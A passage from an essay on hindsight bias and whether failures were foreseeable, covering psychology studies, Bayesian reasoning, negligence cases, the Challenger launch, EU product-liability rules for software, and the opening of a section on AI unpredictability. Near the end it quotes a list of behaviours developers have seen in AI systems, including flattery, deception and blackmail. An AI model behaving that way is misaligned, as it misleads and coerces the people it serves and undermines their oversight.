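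The pooled estimate of *d* = 0.12 also doesn't fit its confidence interval. The preprint's abstract gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.07 to 0.37, and the estimate should normally be near the middle, which is 0.22. If the upper limit is a misprint, the interval may really be about 0.07 to 0.17, which would mean a small but real effect. If the lower limit is a misprint, the interval may run from about −0.13 to 0.37, and the study would then be compatible with no effect or with one nearly as large as most other researchers have found. This doesn't affect the main test, but the 0.12 deserves little weight until someone corrects the error.

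Two surveys estimate the average size of hindsight bias across the wider research. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39 (interval 0.36 to 0.42). *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35 if the groups are equal in size.

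| Source | Data | *d* | Informed people above the uninformed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, first study | 890 people | 0.60 | 73% |
| Chen and colleagues, further study | 608 people | 0.40 | 66% |
| Guilbault and colleagues | 95 studies | 0.39 | 65% |
| Christensen-Szalanski and Willham | 122 studies | about 0.35 | 64% |
| Seda and colleagues, pooled | 431 people | 0.12 | 55% |

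Many studies support this result, so one failed replication does not overturn it, but the failure suggests that the effect depends on the material and the people. Fischhoff's own data had already suggested this, since the Gurkha account produced a large shift in one experiment and almost none in the next.

The average effect is probably a little too high for accidents. Both surveys found unusually large effects for quiz questions, such as the height of a tower, and Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. Accidents are real events with bad outcomes, so both findings suggest a smaller effect for them. The average may also be inflated because 83 of the 95 studies Guilbault and colleagues analysed were published, and journals have tended to favour positive results. The evidence supports a small to moderate effect, perhaps five to ten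 percentage points for an outcome that seemed possible but unlikely. An effect of that size will not make an absurd prediction look obvious, but it can easily change a close judgement, such as the verdict that the classification society could have foreseen the ship fractures.

### A flood and a verdict

People can become much more likely to blame someone for an accident when they judge it to have been only slightly more probable. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski published an experiment about a city that had to decide whether to pay for an operator at a drawbridge, where debris might collect in winter and cause a flood. One group of participants was given the information the city had when it decided, and 76 per cent of them thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution. Another group was also told that the city had gone without the operator and that a flood had followed, and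 57 per cent of them found the city negligent.

Although 24 per cent would have taken the precaution beforehand, more than twice as many condemned the city afterwards for not taking it. The gap is this large partly because participants were to treat the precaution as necessary if the chance of a flood was above 10 per cent, so a small change in their estimate could reverse their judgement. Someone who would have put the chance at 7 per cent beforehand, and who doubles the odds after learning of the flood, puts it at 13 per cent and now judges the precaution necessary.

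Part of the gap may come from outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. People can do this without changing their estimate of the risk. In this experiment the estimates did rise, so hindsight bias contributed, but some participants may also have wanted to hold somebody responsible for the damage.

Real courts have faced such cases. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) opens with one from the Italian city of L'Aquila, where six scientists and a former official met in March 2009 to discuss recent tremors. They concluded that nobody could predict a major earthquake. Six days later an earthquake killed about 300 people, and in 2012 a court sentenced all seven to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. Bernstein and colleagues see hindsight bias in the judgment. They may be right, and an appeal court acquitted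 the six scientists in 2014, but a single trial is weak evidence of bias because nobody knows what the same judge would have thought of the meeting if no earthquake had followed. Experiments can provide that comparison.

### "It had to happen" and "we could have known"

The name "hindsight bias" covers at least three different beliefs, which Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, arrange in levels:

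- **Memory distortion:** "I said it would happen."
- **Inevitability:** "It had to happen."
- **Foreseeability:** "I knew it would happen."

Memory distortion is the easiest to measure, because researchers can compare what people remember with what they wrote down. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to estimate the probability of possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving an event a higher probability than they actually had if they believed it had happened, and a lower one if they believed it hadn't.

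Inevitability and foreseeability are easier to confuse. Suppose a warehouse roof collapses under snow, and an investigator's report contains these sentences:

1. The foreman recalls thinking that the roof would not last the winter.
2. With its drains blocked by ice, the roof was carrying more than its beams could bear, and its collapse was inevitable.
3. The owner should have known.

A calculation of load and strength can show that the collapse was predictable in principle, which is all the second sentence means. To establish the third, the investigator has to find out whether the owner knew about the drains, what the weather forecast was, and what an inspection would have cost. The investigator also needs to check the foreman's recollection against other evidence, such as a dated message, because people misremember their own predictions even when nobody blames them.

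A collapse can be inevitable without being foreseeable, or the reverse. If a beam had a crack deep inside it that no inspection could have found, the collapse may have been inevitable even though no one could have foreseen it. An owner who leaves the drains blocked every winter can foresee a serious risk of collapse, but the collapse is not inevitable, because a thaw may come first.

People sometimes judge an event's inevitability and its foreseeability differently. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in an overview also called *Hindsight Bias*, list a study by Blank and Nestler of Leipzig's candidacy for the Olympic Games, which people looking back perceived as both inevitable and unforeseeable. These judgements can also move in the opposite direction from people's memories of their forecasts. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated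 events about 13 points less foreseeable and about 8 points less inevitable after learning the outcome than before, yet remembered their own forecasts as about 7 points closer to the outcome than they had been.

Roese and Vohs think that people who believe an event was foreseeable also believe it was inevitable, because saying they "knew" it would happen implies that it was going to. This fits a statement such as "I knew that Obama would win", but it fits engineering less well, because the useful forecast there is usually that something might well fail. Roese and Vohs themselves call the evidence for the levels sparse.

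### Why the past looks clearer than it was

One cause is selective recall. When people learn an outcome, they more easily remember things that agree with it. In a study that Roese and Vohs describe, participants learned that a company's shares had either risen or fallen, and the thoughts that then came to mind mostly matched the outcome they had heard. An engineer recalling the weeks before an accident will probably remember an odd noise from the pump more readily than the many days when the pump sounded normal.

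Hindsight bias may be a by-product of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) starts from the findings of Groß and colleagues (2023), who had people estimate quantities such as the populations of countries and later recall their estimates. People's memories of their estimates moved towards the truth even when they had learned only the figures for *other* countries, and their estimates for new countries also improved. Similarly, a metallurgist who has spent ten years on brittle steel has difficulty recalling what a competent person without that experience would have expected.

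Knowing an outcome biases people's judgement more when they also learn a plausible cause. Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Yopchick and Kim in which people read about an invented battle and estimated how likely each side's victory would seem to a reader who did not know the result. Some learned who had won and that the winners had better discipline. They thought an uninformed reader would have expected that victory. Others showed no bias after learning who had won and that the winners had begun by marching west, which did not explain the victory.

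The more completely accident investigators trace the causes of a disaster, the harder it is for readers to imagine it not happening. Roese and Vohs warn that new tools for visualising data may strengthen hindsight bias for this reason. An animation that follows a crack from a bad weld across a deck explains the fracture well, but it omits the bad welds that never caused one. Fischhoff compared this kind of reasoning to solving a maze backwards from the exit, which hides the places where someone coming from the entrance could have gone wrong.

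The last cause of hindsight bias is that people who find an outcome easy to explain tend to mistake that ease for likelihood. Researchers have tested this by asking people for either two explanations of an outcome, which is easy, or ten, which is hard. Those asked for two showed more hindsight bias, even though those who found ten had more reasons to think the outcome likely. The difference disappeared when experimenters led people to attribute the feeling of ease or difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

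### When people say that nobody could have known

Hindsight can also make an event look less predictable than it was, for instance when the outcome is surprising. In the battle experiment, some participants learned that the side with worse discipline had won. They overestimated how strongly uninformed readers would expect the other side to win. The difference in discipline made the result seem unlikely, and they had no explanation for why the less disciplined side had won anyway.

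According to Roese and Vohs, drawing on work by the psychologist Mark Pezzo and others, a surprising outcome produces ordinary hindsight bias only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. This would mean that the same failure can look unforeseeable in its first weeks and obvious a few years later, even though the evidence about who could have known has not changed. The Hasselt collapse baffled engineers in 1938, but anyone who has since learned how notches and cold affect steel can explain it easily.

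Blame can also change how foreseeable an event seems. In 1991 Mark and Mellor found that people who had lost their jobs in a layoff thought it less foreseeable than people who had not. A laid-off worker who admits that there were signs has to explain why he didn't look for another job, whereas his neighbour can safely say that everyone saw it coming. Since the study began after the layoff, it cannot show which group was closer to the truth. The workers may have been protecting themselves, the neighbours may have been showing hindsight bias, or both.

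Bad news does not always have this effect. Supporters of Benjamin Netanyahu showed more hindsight bias than his opponents after he lost the Israeli election of 1999. Republicans also showed more than Democrats after Joe Biden won in 2020, as Kara-Yakoubian (2024) reports in *Republicans showed more hindsight bias than Democrats for Biden’s win*. To reconcile these results, Roese and Vohs suggest that people who controlled a situation protect themselves by saying they could not have foreseen the outcome, while people who only watched have no blame to avoid and can flatter themselves that they knew. Ordinary voters belong to the second group.

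If that is right, the two sides in an argument about an accident will err in opposite directions. The designer will tend to call the failure unforeseeable, an outside critic will tend to call it obvious, and both may be sincere. This is a reason for some suspicion of the Ship Structure Committee's letter about the *Capitan*, and also of the confidence of anyone who reads about the ship today. Averaging the two views would be a mistake, though, because one error may be larger than the other.

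### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias does very little to reduce it. Fischhoff found in 1977 that people who had been told about the bias and asked to avoid it showed it anyway, and later researchers have mostly found the same. Kamin and Rachlinski included a third group, which knew about the flood and was told to guard against hindsight. In that group, 56 per cent found the city negligent, compared with 57 per cent of those who knew about the flood but weren't given that instruction.

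The method with the best record of reducing hindsight bias is to explain how things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs describe a study by Arkes and colleagues in which clinicians read a patient's symptoms and several possible diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal and brain injury, and then learned which diagnosis was correct. Some first had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be correct. This reduced their hindsight bias but didn't remove it. The method seems to work because it reminds people of facts that selective recall leaves out and gives them a causal explanation for the outcomes that didn't happen.

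For the warehouse roof, an investigator would write down how the same building, with the same blocked drains, might have got through the winter, rather than just note that it might have. Perhaps a thaw usually comes by February, or the caretaker cleared the drains in most years but was ill in this one. The investigator should avoid alternatives that only explain the collapse again. "If the owner had inspected the drains, the roof would have held" describes a different outcome, but it also attributes the collapse to the owner's mistake, and Roese and Vohs report that thoughts of this kind can increase the bias. They also advise stopping at two or three alternatives, because someone who struggles to find a tenth may conclude that the collapse was inevitable.

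The reviewers disagree about how well such methods work. Roese and Vohs call this one consistently effective. Guilbault and colleagues found that, on average, the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. These findings could both be right if that average combines better methods with warnings that don't work, but it is still a reason for caution. Blank and colleagues reviewed the attempts in 2007 and concluded that reducing the bias by a sizeable amount usually takes a great deal of effort.

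A more recent experiment had more encouraging results. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome first judged its probability in hindsight, giving it 59 per cent on average. When then asked to judge it as if in foresight, they lowered it to 49 per cent, about the level that other participants gave when they answered the foresight question first. Fischhoff's students had failed at much the same task, but they had answered only once. Having to give both figures may help people notice that the questions are different. But people may also simply infer that the researcher expects a lower number the second time, which would not help an investigator who does not know how far to lower an estimate.

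With a written forecast, nobody has to remember what they expected. Scientists often register their predictions before an experiment partly for this reason, although Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?* that people had taken the need for this protection for granted. A written forecast does less to stop the outcome from seeming inevitable. After a roof collapses, an engineer can read her own note from March giving it a 5 per cent chance of collapse and still feel that she should have written 50.

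Experience in the field does not reliably reduce the bias either. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people who knew the subject well, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise and bias.

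## When is it fair to say afterwards that a failure was foreseeable?

Even though neither warnings nor expertise reliably removes hindsight bias, investigators would go too far if they ignored the outcome altogether, because people change their minds after a failure partly through ordinary learning.

Suppose a company designs a new pump. Its engineers think there is a 20 per cent chance that the design has a basic flaw, in which case half the pumps will fail in their first year. If the design is sound, only 2 per cent will. Before any pump has run, the expected failure rate is

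$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.02 = 0.116$$

or 11.6 per cent. Then the first pump fails. A flawed design produces failures far more often than a sound one, so the failure points to a flaw. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the probability of a flaw rises from 20 per cent to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.116} \approx 0.86$$

and the expected failure rate for the next pump rises to 0.86 × 0.5 + 0.14 × 0.02, or about 43 per cent. An engineer who still expected 11.6 per cent would be ignoring evidence. (If the first pump had survived its year, the estimate would have dropped to about 7 per cent.)

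The new figure, 43 per cent, is an estimate of how the pumps behave. Blame depends on what the engineers knew when they approved the design, which the failure cannot change. Say a failed pump costs £1 million, and a backup that would prevent the loss costs £200,000. Beforehand, a backup would have saved £116,000 on average, less than its price, so leaving it out was reasonable. Afterwards it would save about £430,000, so the company should fit backups to the remaining pumps. An inquiry that used the 43 per cent to condemn the original decision would be judging the engineers by an estimate they did not have when they made it.

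The company's defence does depend on putting the chance of a flaw at 20 per cent. If a competent engineer with the same drawings would have put it at 60 per cent, the expected failure rate would have been about 31 per cent, and the backup would have been worth its price. So someone has to judge how strongly the drawings pointed to a flaw. The pump's failure may be relevant to that judgement, even though it can seem not to be.

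### Hedden's defence of hindsight

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that the fact that a failure happened is often evidence that it was foreseeable. He agrees that good evidence is sometimes misleading, and that evidence does not become stronger because its conclusion turns out to be true. But people looking back are usually unsure what the earlier evidence was and how strongly it pointed to the outcome, and Hedden thinks the outcome is a clue to both.

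In one study he discusses, participants judged how probable a train derailment had been. They read expert testimony on the causes of derailments, an official declaration that the track was hazardous and the railway's appeal against it. A long-serving railway employee would also have seen and heard things that a short briefing can't convey. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so someone who learns that the train derailed can infer that the unseen evidence probably pointed towards a derailment.

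Learning the outcome can also help someone who already has all the evidence judge what it supports. Hedden imagines a person using raw data to calculate how likely people exposed to a certain chemical are to get a rare cancer. The person cannot remember how to write one step of the formula. One version gives a probability of 0.999 and the other 0.001, and they seem equally likely to be right. If an exposed patient then gets the cancer, the first version is almost certainly correct, so the data almost certainly supported the higher probability all along.

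*Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* applies similar reasoning to people's own past opinions. If people trust their own judgement but are unsure how likely they had thought an event was, they should raise their estimate of that earlier probability once the event happens. In a comment on the post, its author adds that this leads to overestimation only if their estimate was accurate before they raised it.

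Accident investigators make ordinary mistakes, so they have every reason to check their reading of the evidence against what happened. This holds even if, as one might object, a perfect reasoner would see at once how strongly the evidence supported a conclusion and would learn nothing about that from the outcome. Hedden replies that even a perfect reasoner can have grounds for self-doubt, for instance if she learns that her coffee contained a drug that causes unnoticed errors in logic in 99 per cent of the people who are given it.

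How far an investigator should move depends on how unsure she is. Suppose she thinks the earlier evidence made a flood either 5 or 15 per cent likely and cannot choose between the two readings. Her best estimate is 10 per cent. A flood is three times as likely on the second reading, so after a flood she should favour that reading by three to one, which moves her estimate to 12.5 per cent. In general, if *m* is her average estimate and *v* is its variance (the square of the standard deviation), the new estimate should be

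$$m + \frac{v}{m}$$

provided that evidence of this sort is a reliable guide to how often things happen.

By this formula, the students in Fischhoff's first experiment may have been less irrational than they look. The four possible endings had an average probability of 25 per cent, and learning an ending raised the probability students gave it by 10.8 points on average. That would be the right shift for someone whose estimate had a standard deviation of about 16 points, and that much uncertainty is not unreasonable after reading 150 words about an unfamiliar war. Most of the endings were false, but that makes no difference because the students had no reason to doubt them.

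But people can shift their estimates by a reasonable amount for a bad reason. In the experiment with the invented battle, people who learned the winner but no plausible cause of the victory showed no bias. If they had been reasoning as Hedden describes, learning who won should have been enough to shift their estimates. Hedden accepts that people may shift too far, or for irrelevant reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. He has shown that an upward shift is not always a mistake, but the experiments still give good reason to doubt that people shift by the right amount.

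His argument is weakest for new technology. He assumes that evidence usually points towards the truth, except in a world where a demon plants misleading evidence. But an unsuspected flaw in a test can also make evidence misleading. The Comet crashes proved that the cabin was prone to fatigue, but de Havilland's own test had suggested otherwise. An investigator who inferred from the crashes that the company's test results must have contained warning signs would have been wrong.

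The outcome also becomes less useful as better evidence turns up. A derailment is a clue to what the track inspector saw, but once an inquiry has the inspector's notebook, the derailment adds little. Wittlin argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that courts and scholars have concentrated on shielding jurors from outcomes, although a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision. Such evidence is most useful when the decision left few records. Where there are records, an inquiry should study them first and use the outcome only to fill the gaps.

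### Judging a decision by its result

Hedden's argument gives much less support to outcome bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated a classic experiment on this bias by Baron and Hershey. The 692 participants read about a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. Some participants read that the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed, and then all of them rated the decision to operate.

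They rated the same decision much more highly after a success than after a failure. The effect size (*d*) was between 0.77 and 1.1, at least twice the average for hindsight bias. It was only 0.21 to 0.53 in the original experiment, but that study had just 20 participants, who each saw both outcomes, and some repeated their earlier rating. Aiyer and colleagues found outcome bias even among people who said the outcome should not count (*d* = 0.64, with a wide interval of 0.21 to 1.08).

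Participants already knew the risk, so one failed operation told them almost nothing new about it. The decision also looks good on the numbers they had. If the figure of 70 applies to patients who survive the operation, the operation raises the man's average remaining life from 10 years to 13.8. Nothing in the story suggests that the doctor had private doubts about this patient.

In accidents, hindsight bias and outcome bias usually occur together. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, by Kneer and Skoczeń, reports ten experiments with 2,043 people. Compared with a neutral outcome, a harmful one made people think harm had been more probable, which made them more likely to attribute negligence. An inquiry should therefore establish how large the risk looked at the time of the decision before it discusses whether the decision was acceptable.

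### Fair tests

A good place to start is with records dated before the failure. They should show who gave a warning, who received it, what failure it described and how likely the writer thought that failure was. One alarming memo is not enough, because large projects produce thousands of documents, and after an accident investigators can search all of them for one whose warning came true.

Anyone judging whether a failure was foreseeable needs to count the similar warnings that came to nothing, as well as the one that came true. If the staff of a plant report 200 odd vibrations a year, and one report in ten years precedes a breakdown, then the chance that any given report signals a breakdown is 1 in 2,000. Nobody could shut the plant down for every report. However, a warning that led someone to repair a fault should not count as a false alarm, because the repair prevented the failure. A near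 miss, such as a crack that stops just short of disaster, is hardly evidence of safety, even though it did no harm.

Even a small probability can justify a cheap check. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. An owner is negligent for omitting a precaution if

$$B < PL$$

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss it would cause. The pump company's choice about the backup followed the same rule. *P* has to be the probability on the earlier evidence, not the one after the accident. And *B* is easy to set too low, because an investigator knows which check would have found the fault. If ten checks looked equally sensible at the time, the fair price is closer to the cost of all ten.

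To find out what the earlier evidence supported, an inquiry can show it to competent people who don't know the outcome. Hedden worries that measures such as withholding the outcome from jurors may be counterproductive, because they remove a real clue. An inquiry can meet much of this objection by collecting blind estimates first, then revealing the outcome and asking the same people to explain any change in their estimates. *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (2021) reports that some of the methods it tried for reducing the effect of knowing an outcome look promising for criminal courts.

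Judges who don't know the outcome should be given everything the party had on the date in question, because a selection made by someone who knows the outcome may reveal it. They should also see files from projects that went well, or they will guess that something went wrong.

Lastly, the inquiry should judge whether the kind of failure was foreseeable separately from whether the particular failure was. Almost any failure is foreseeable if it is described as vaguely as "something may break", but adding enough detail makes almost any failure unforeseeable. The inquiry should use the level of detail at which someone given a warning would have known what to do differently.

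### Challenger

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is a hard case for these tests. The warnings were unusually explicit, but a historian who studied the decision carefully thinks that outsiders misread them. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers traced the accident to a joint in one of the two booster rockets. The rubber O-rings that should have sealed the joint against hot gas failed in the cold. The air temperature was 36°F (2°C), 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than at any earlier launch.

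Dated records from before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 are strong evidence that the failure of its booster joint was foreseeable. On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, wrote to the company's vice-president of engineering that a leak in a booster joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order", with loss of life. His memo did not single out cold weather. In August, Thiokol sent laboratory test results to the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA. Engineers had squeezed a rubber sealing ring between two plates and then moved the plates slightly apart. At 100°F (38°C) the ring sprang back and stayed in contact. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In flight, the joint had to seal within a fraction of a second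 of ignition.

The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA's managers at Marshall challenged the evidence. After a private discussion, Thiokol's senior managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

So the engineers had foreseen the kind of failure six months earlier, and by the last evening they had come close to foreseeing the particular one. They named the part, the cause and the launch, but they could not say how likely the disaster was, and some expected the joint to fail on the pad if it failed at all. The failure was more foreseeable for Thiokol's managers and Marshall's booster managers, who received the warning directly, than for the officials who gave the final approval to launch, who did not know about the engineers' objections.

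In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the signals in this record were mixed, weak or routine at the time, and look clear only because investigators took them out of context and listed them together. Engineers first found damage to a ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it and concluded that the joint had a margin of safety, and the shuttle flew again without trouble. Each time more damage appeared, it seemed to fit what they had already accepted, a gradual process Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance. A very cold launch in January 1985 left worrying soot behind a ring, but engineers regarded such cold in Florida as a freak event that was unlikely to recur soon.

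The count of harmless warnings partly supports her. The commission found heat damage to these joints on seven of the 24 earlier flights, and all seven returned safely. But this is weak evidence of safety, because even if such damage had destroyed the shuttle 35 per cent of the time, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of seven safe returns in a row (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, objected more fundamentally that the designers had never intended the rings to erode, so any erosion meant that they did not understand the joint, and a "margin" calculated from the depth of the damage did not make it safe.

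Vaughan's argument is also fairly strong for the last evening before the launch, judging only by the charts the engineers showed. Hot gas had blown past a ring on the coldest earlier flight, but also on one at 75°F. Temperature therefore seemed to make little difference, and when the managers asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he could not.

The charts left out the flights with no damage. When the commission included them, it found damage on all four flights with ring temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300 (35 in 10,626). This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data. But the engineers had already named temperature as the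 danger, and anyone with the flight records could have made the comparison in an hour.

The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) later did a fuller analysis using only data from before the accident. They estimated at least a 13 per cent chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F (−1°C), compared with at least 2 per cent at 60°F (16°C). They knew the outcome when they chose their method, so their estimate shows what the data could support rather than what someone would have calculated that night.

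*Carter Racing*, a business-school exercise by Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin, also serves as a rough blind test. Students decide whether to enter a car in a race after several engine failures, using data that are Challenger's in disguise. Most groups decide to race, and few ask for the temperatures of the races without failures. This is good evidence that intelligent people can miss the pattern when they don't know the outcome. But no lives are at stake in the exercise, and the students do not have the test of the rubber rings or a formal recommendation from the engineers to wait.

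Most of what remains to be judged depends on how difficult the precaution was. Redesigning the joint would have been slow and expensive, but waiting for a warmer day would have taken only a day or two, and the shuttle program had already postponed this launch several times. Even a 2 per cent chance of losing seven people and a spacecraft justified that delay. Vaughan explains convincingly why reasonable engineers kept the shuttle flying between 1981 and 1985. Her account of the final decision is less convincing, because the managers had no experience of launching below 53°F and treated the lack of proof that the cold was dangerous as a reason to launch.

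### Whose foresight counts in court

Courts usually judge foreseeability by what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen. In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted under a wharf where welders were working, and about two days later it caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water. The Privy Council in London heard the final appeal in 1961, and Viscount Simonds warned against judging by hindsight: "After the event even a fool is wise." The council held that the operators were not liable for the fire, even though they could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf.

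The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire also sued, with different evidence, and won in 1966. The judge in their case found that the *Wagon Mound*'s chief engineer should have known that the oil could catch fire, though only in rare circumstances. The Privy Council held that a reasonable person would not ignore even a small risk when avoiding it cost nothing, and there had been no good reason to spill the oil. The two cases led to opposite findings about the same fire partly because the wharf's owners had little incentive to look for evidence that it was foreseeable, since their own welders had started it.

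In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords held that the foreseen harm has to match the actual harm in kind, but not in how it happens. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the paraffin vapour exploded. He fell in and was severely burned. Anyone could have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion itself was unforeseeable.

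The weakness of this rule is that judges have to decide what counts as the same kind of accident. A year later, the Court of Appeal heard *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, in which an asbestos cement cover had slipped into a bath of extremely hot liquid. Burns from a splash were foreseeable, but the heat changed the cover chemically and the liquid erupted a minute or two later, burning a worker standing nearby. The court treated an eruption as different in kind from a splash, and the worker lost. It is hard to see why an explosion of paraffin vapour should count as a lamp burn when an eruption of hot liquid does not count as a splash. The rule is still useful, because it stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that no one could have predicted every detail.

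### Knowledge that a manufacturer could reach

Courts set a higher standard for manufacturers under European product liability law. A 1985 directive made them liable for defective products even if they had not been careless, but excused them if they could prove that the defect was impossible to discover with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence. Under Britain's version, the test was what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered", and the European Commission complained that this allowed producers to use ordinary industry practice as an excuse.

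In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice ruled that producers are judged against the state of knowledge, including the most advanced, regardless of industry custom or what they actually knew, provided that the knowledge was accessible when the product went into circulation. The Commission still lost, because it had not shown that British courts would misapply the rule. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court, contrasted research in an international English-language journal with a paper by an academic in Manchuria in a local Chinese-language journal, which a manufacturer could fairly miss. By this standard, the notched-bar research in print by 1941 would have counted against a maker of ship plate even if the maker had never read it.

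In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge had to decide whether the defence covers a known danger that nobody can detect in the individual product. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when doctors knew that some donated blood was infected but had no test to show which bags. The judge held that the defence does not apply, so a maker who knows that some of its products are harmful cannot use it, even if there is no way to tell which ones.

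### The new European rules and software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Until a correction in May 2026, the wording was "after 9 December", and the old directive covered only products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December.

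Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had done so in June. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted that Ireland had not yet published a draft, although the responsible government department had indicated it would meet the deadline. Britain is no longer bound by EU directives, but its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products too. The final report is not expected until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

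The new directive keeps the development-risk defence. The test is the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge", and the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the directive's purpose, repeat the Court's standard. In the text that the Council of the European Union issued in 2024, they refer to the most advanced accessible knowledge rather than what the company actually knew. Unlike Hand's formula, the standard does not mention what it would have cost to find the defect. The defence may also vary between countries, because a member state can keep existing rules that deny it, or deny it for particular types of product if the public interest justifies doing so.

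Software now counts as a product, which makes it harder to decide which date's knowledge matters. A kettle manufacturer loses control of a kettle when it is sold, but a software company keeps control of its product for as long as it can supply updates. The directive therefore usually doesn't let the company escape liability by proving that the defect arose after the sale, if the cause was software under its control or the lack of an update needed for safety. For the same reason, the development-risk defence refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control".

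That "or" could cause disputes. Suppose nobody could have discovered a flaw when a program came out in January, but researchers publish a way to find it in June, and the flaw injures someone in September. The company might argue that the state of knowledge in January is enough for its defence. The recital on the defence mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the company had to keep up with research until September. This reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since the company can still correct the program, unlike a company that sold a kettle years ago.

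According to the recitals, a product that keeps learning counts as newly supplied on the date its learning changes it substantially, so the relevant knowledge is what was available on that date. The recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Listing every conceivable side effect does not avoid liability either. The recital on unexpected behaviour concerns whether a product is defective, not the development-risk defence, so a manufacturer could still try to prove that no accessible knowledge would have revealed the defect. But a manufacturer who designs a product to change after sale has accepted that it may do things nobody specified, which makes it difficult to claim that the general danger was undiscoverable.

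## In what sense is the behaviour of AI systems unpredictable?

AI companies sometimes call their own products unpredictable. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI models were "very unpredictable" and "inherently statistical systems". His essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, dated 26 January 2026 by Kahn (2026), says that AI systems have proved "unpredictable and difficult to control", and lists obsessions, flattery, laziness, deception and blackmail among the behaviours developers have seen. But it also says that AI systems get "predictably better" at nearly every measurable mental skill as developers add computing power and training tasks.

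Amodei is describing three different things. "Statistical" refers to particular answers, which can differ when someone asks the same question twice. This seems to put a chatbot's answers in the bottom grade of the five-grade scale, with the decaying atom. The list of bad habits covers kinds of behaviour that developers did not intend. Amodei is saying that developers failed to foresee them, which leaves open whether an affordable test would have revealed them. "Predictably better" refers to average skill, which, according to Amodei, people can already forecast from existing knowledge.

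### Would controlling every parameter make a model predictable?

In the April 2026 exchange about steel, the second commenter thought that a language model would be predictable in theory if someone controlled everything that went into training and using it. How far this is true depends on where the variation in the model's behaviour comes from.

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed during use. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary from the text so far. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

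$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

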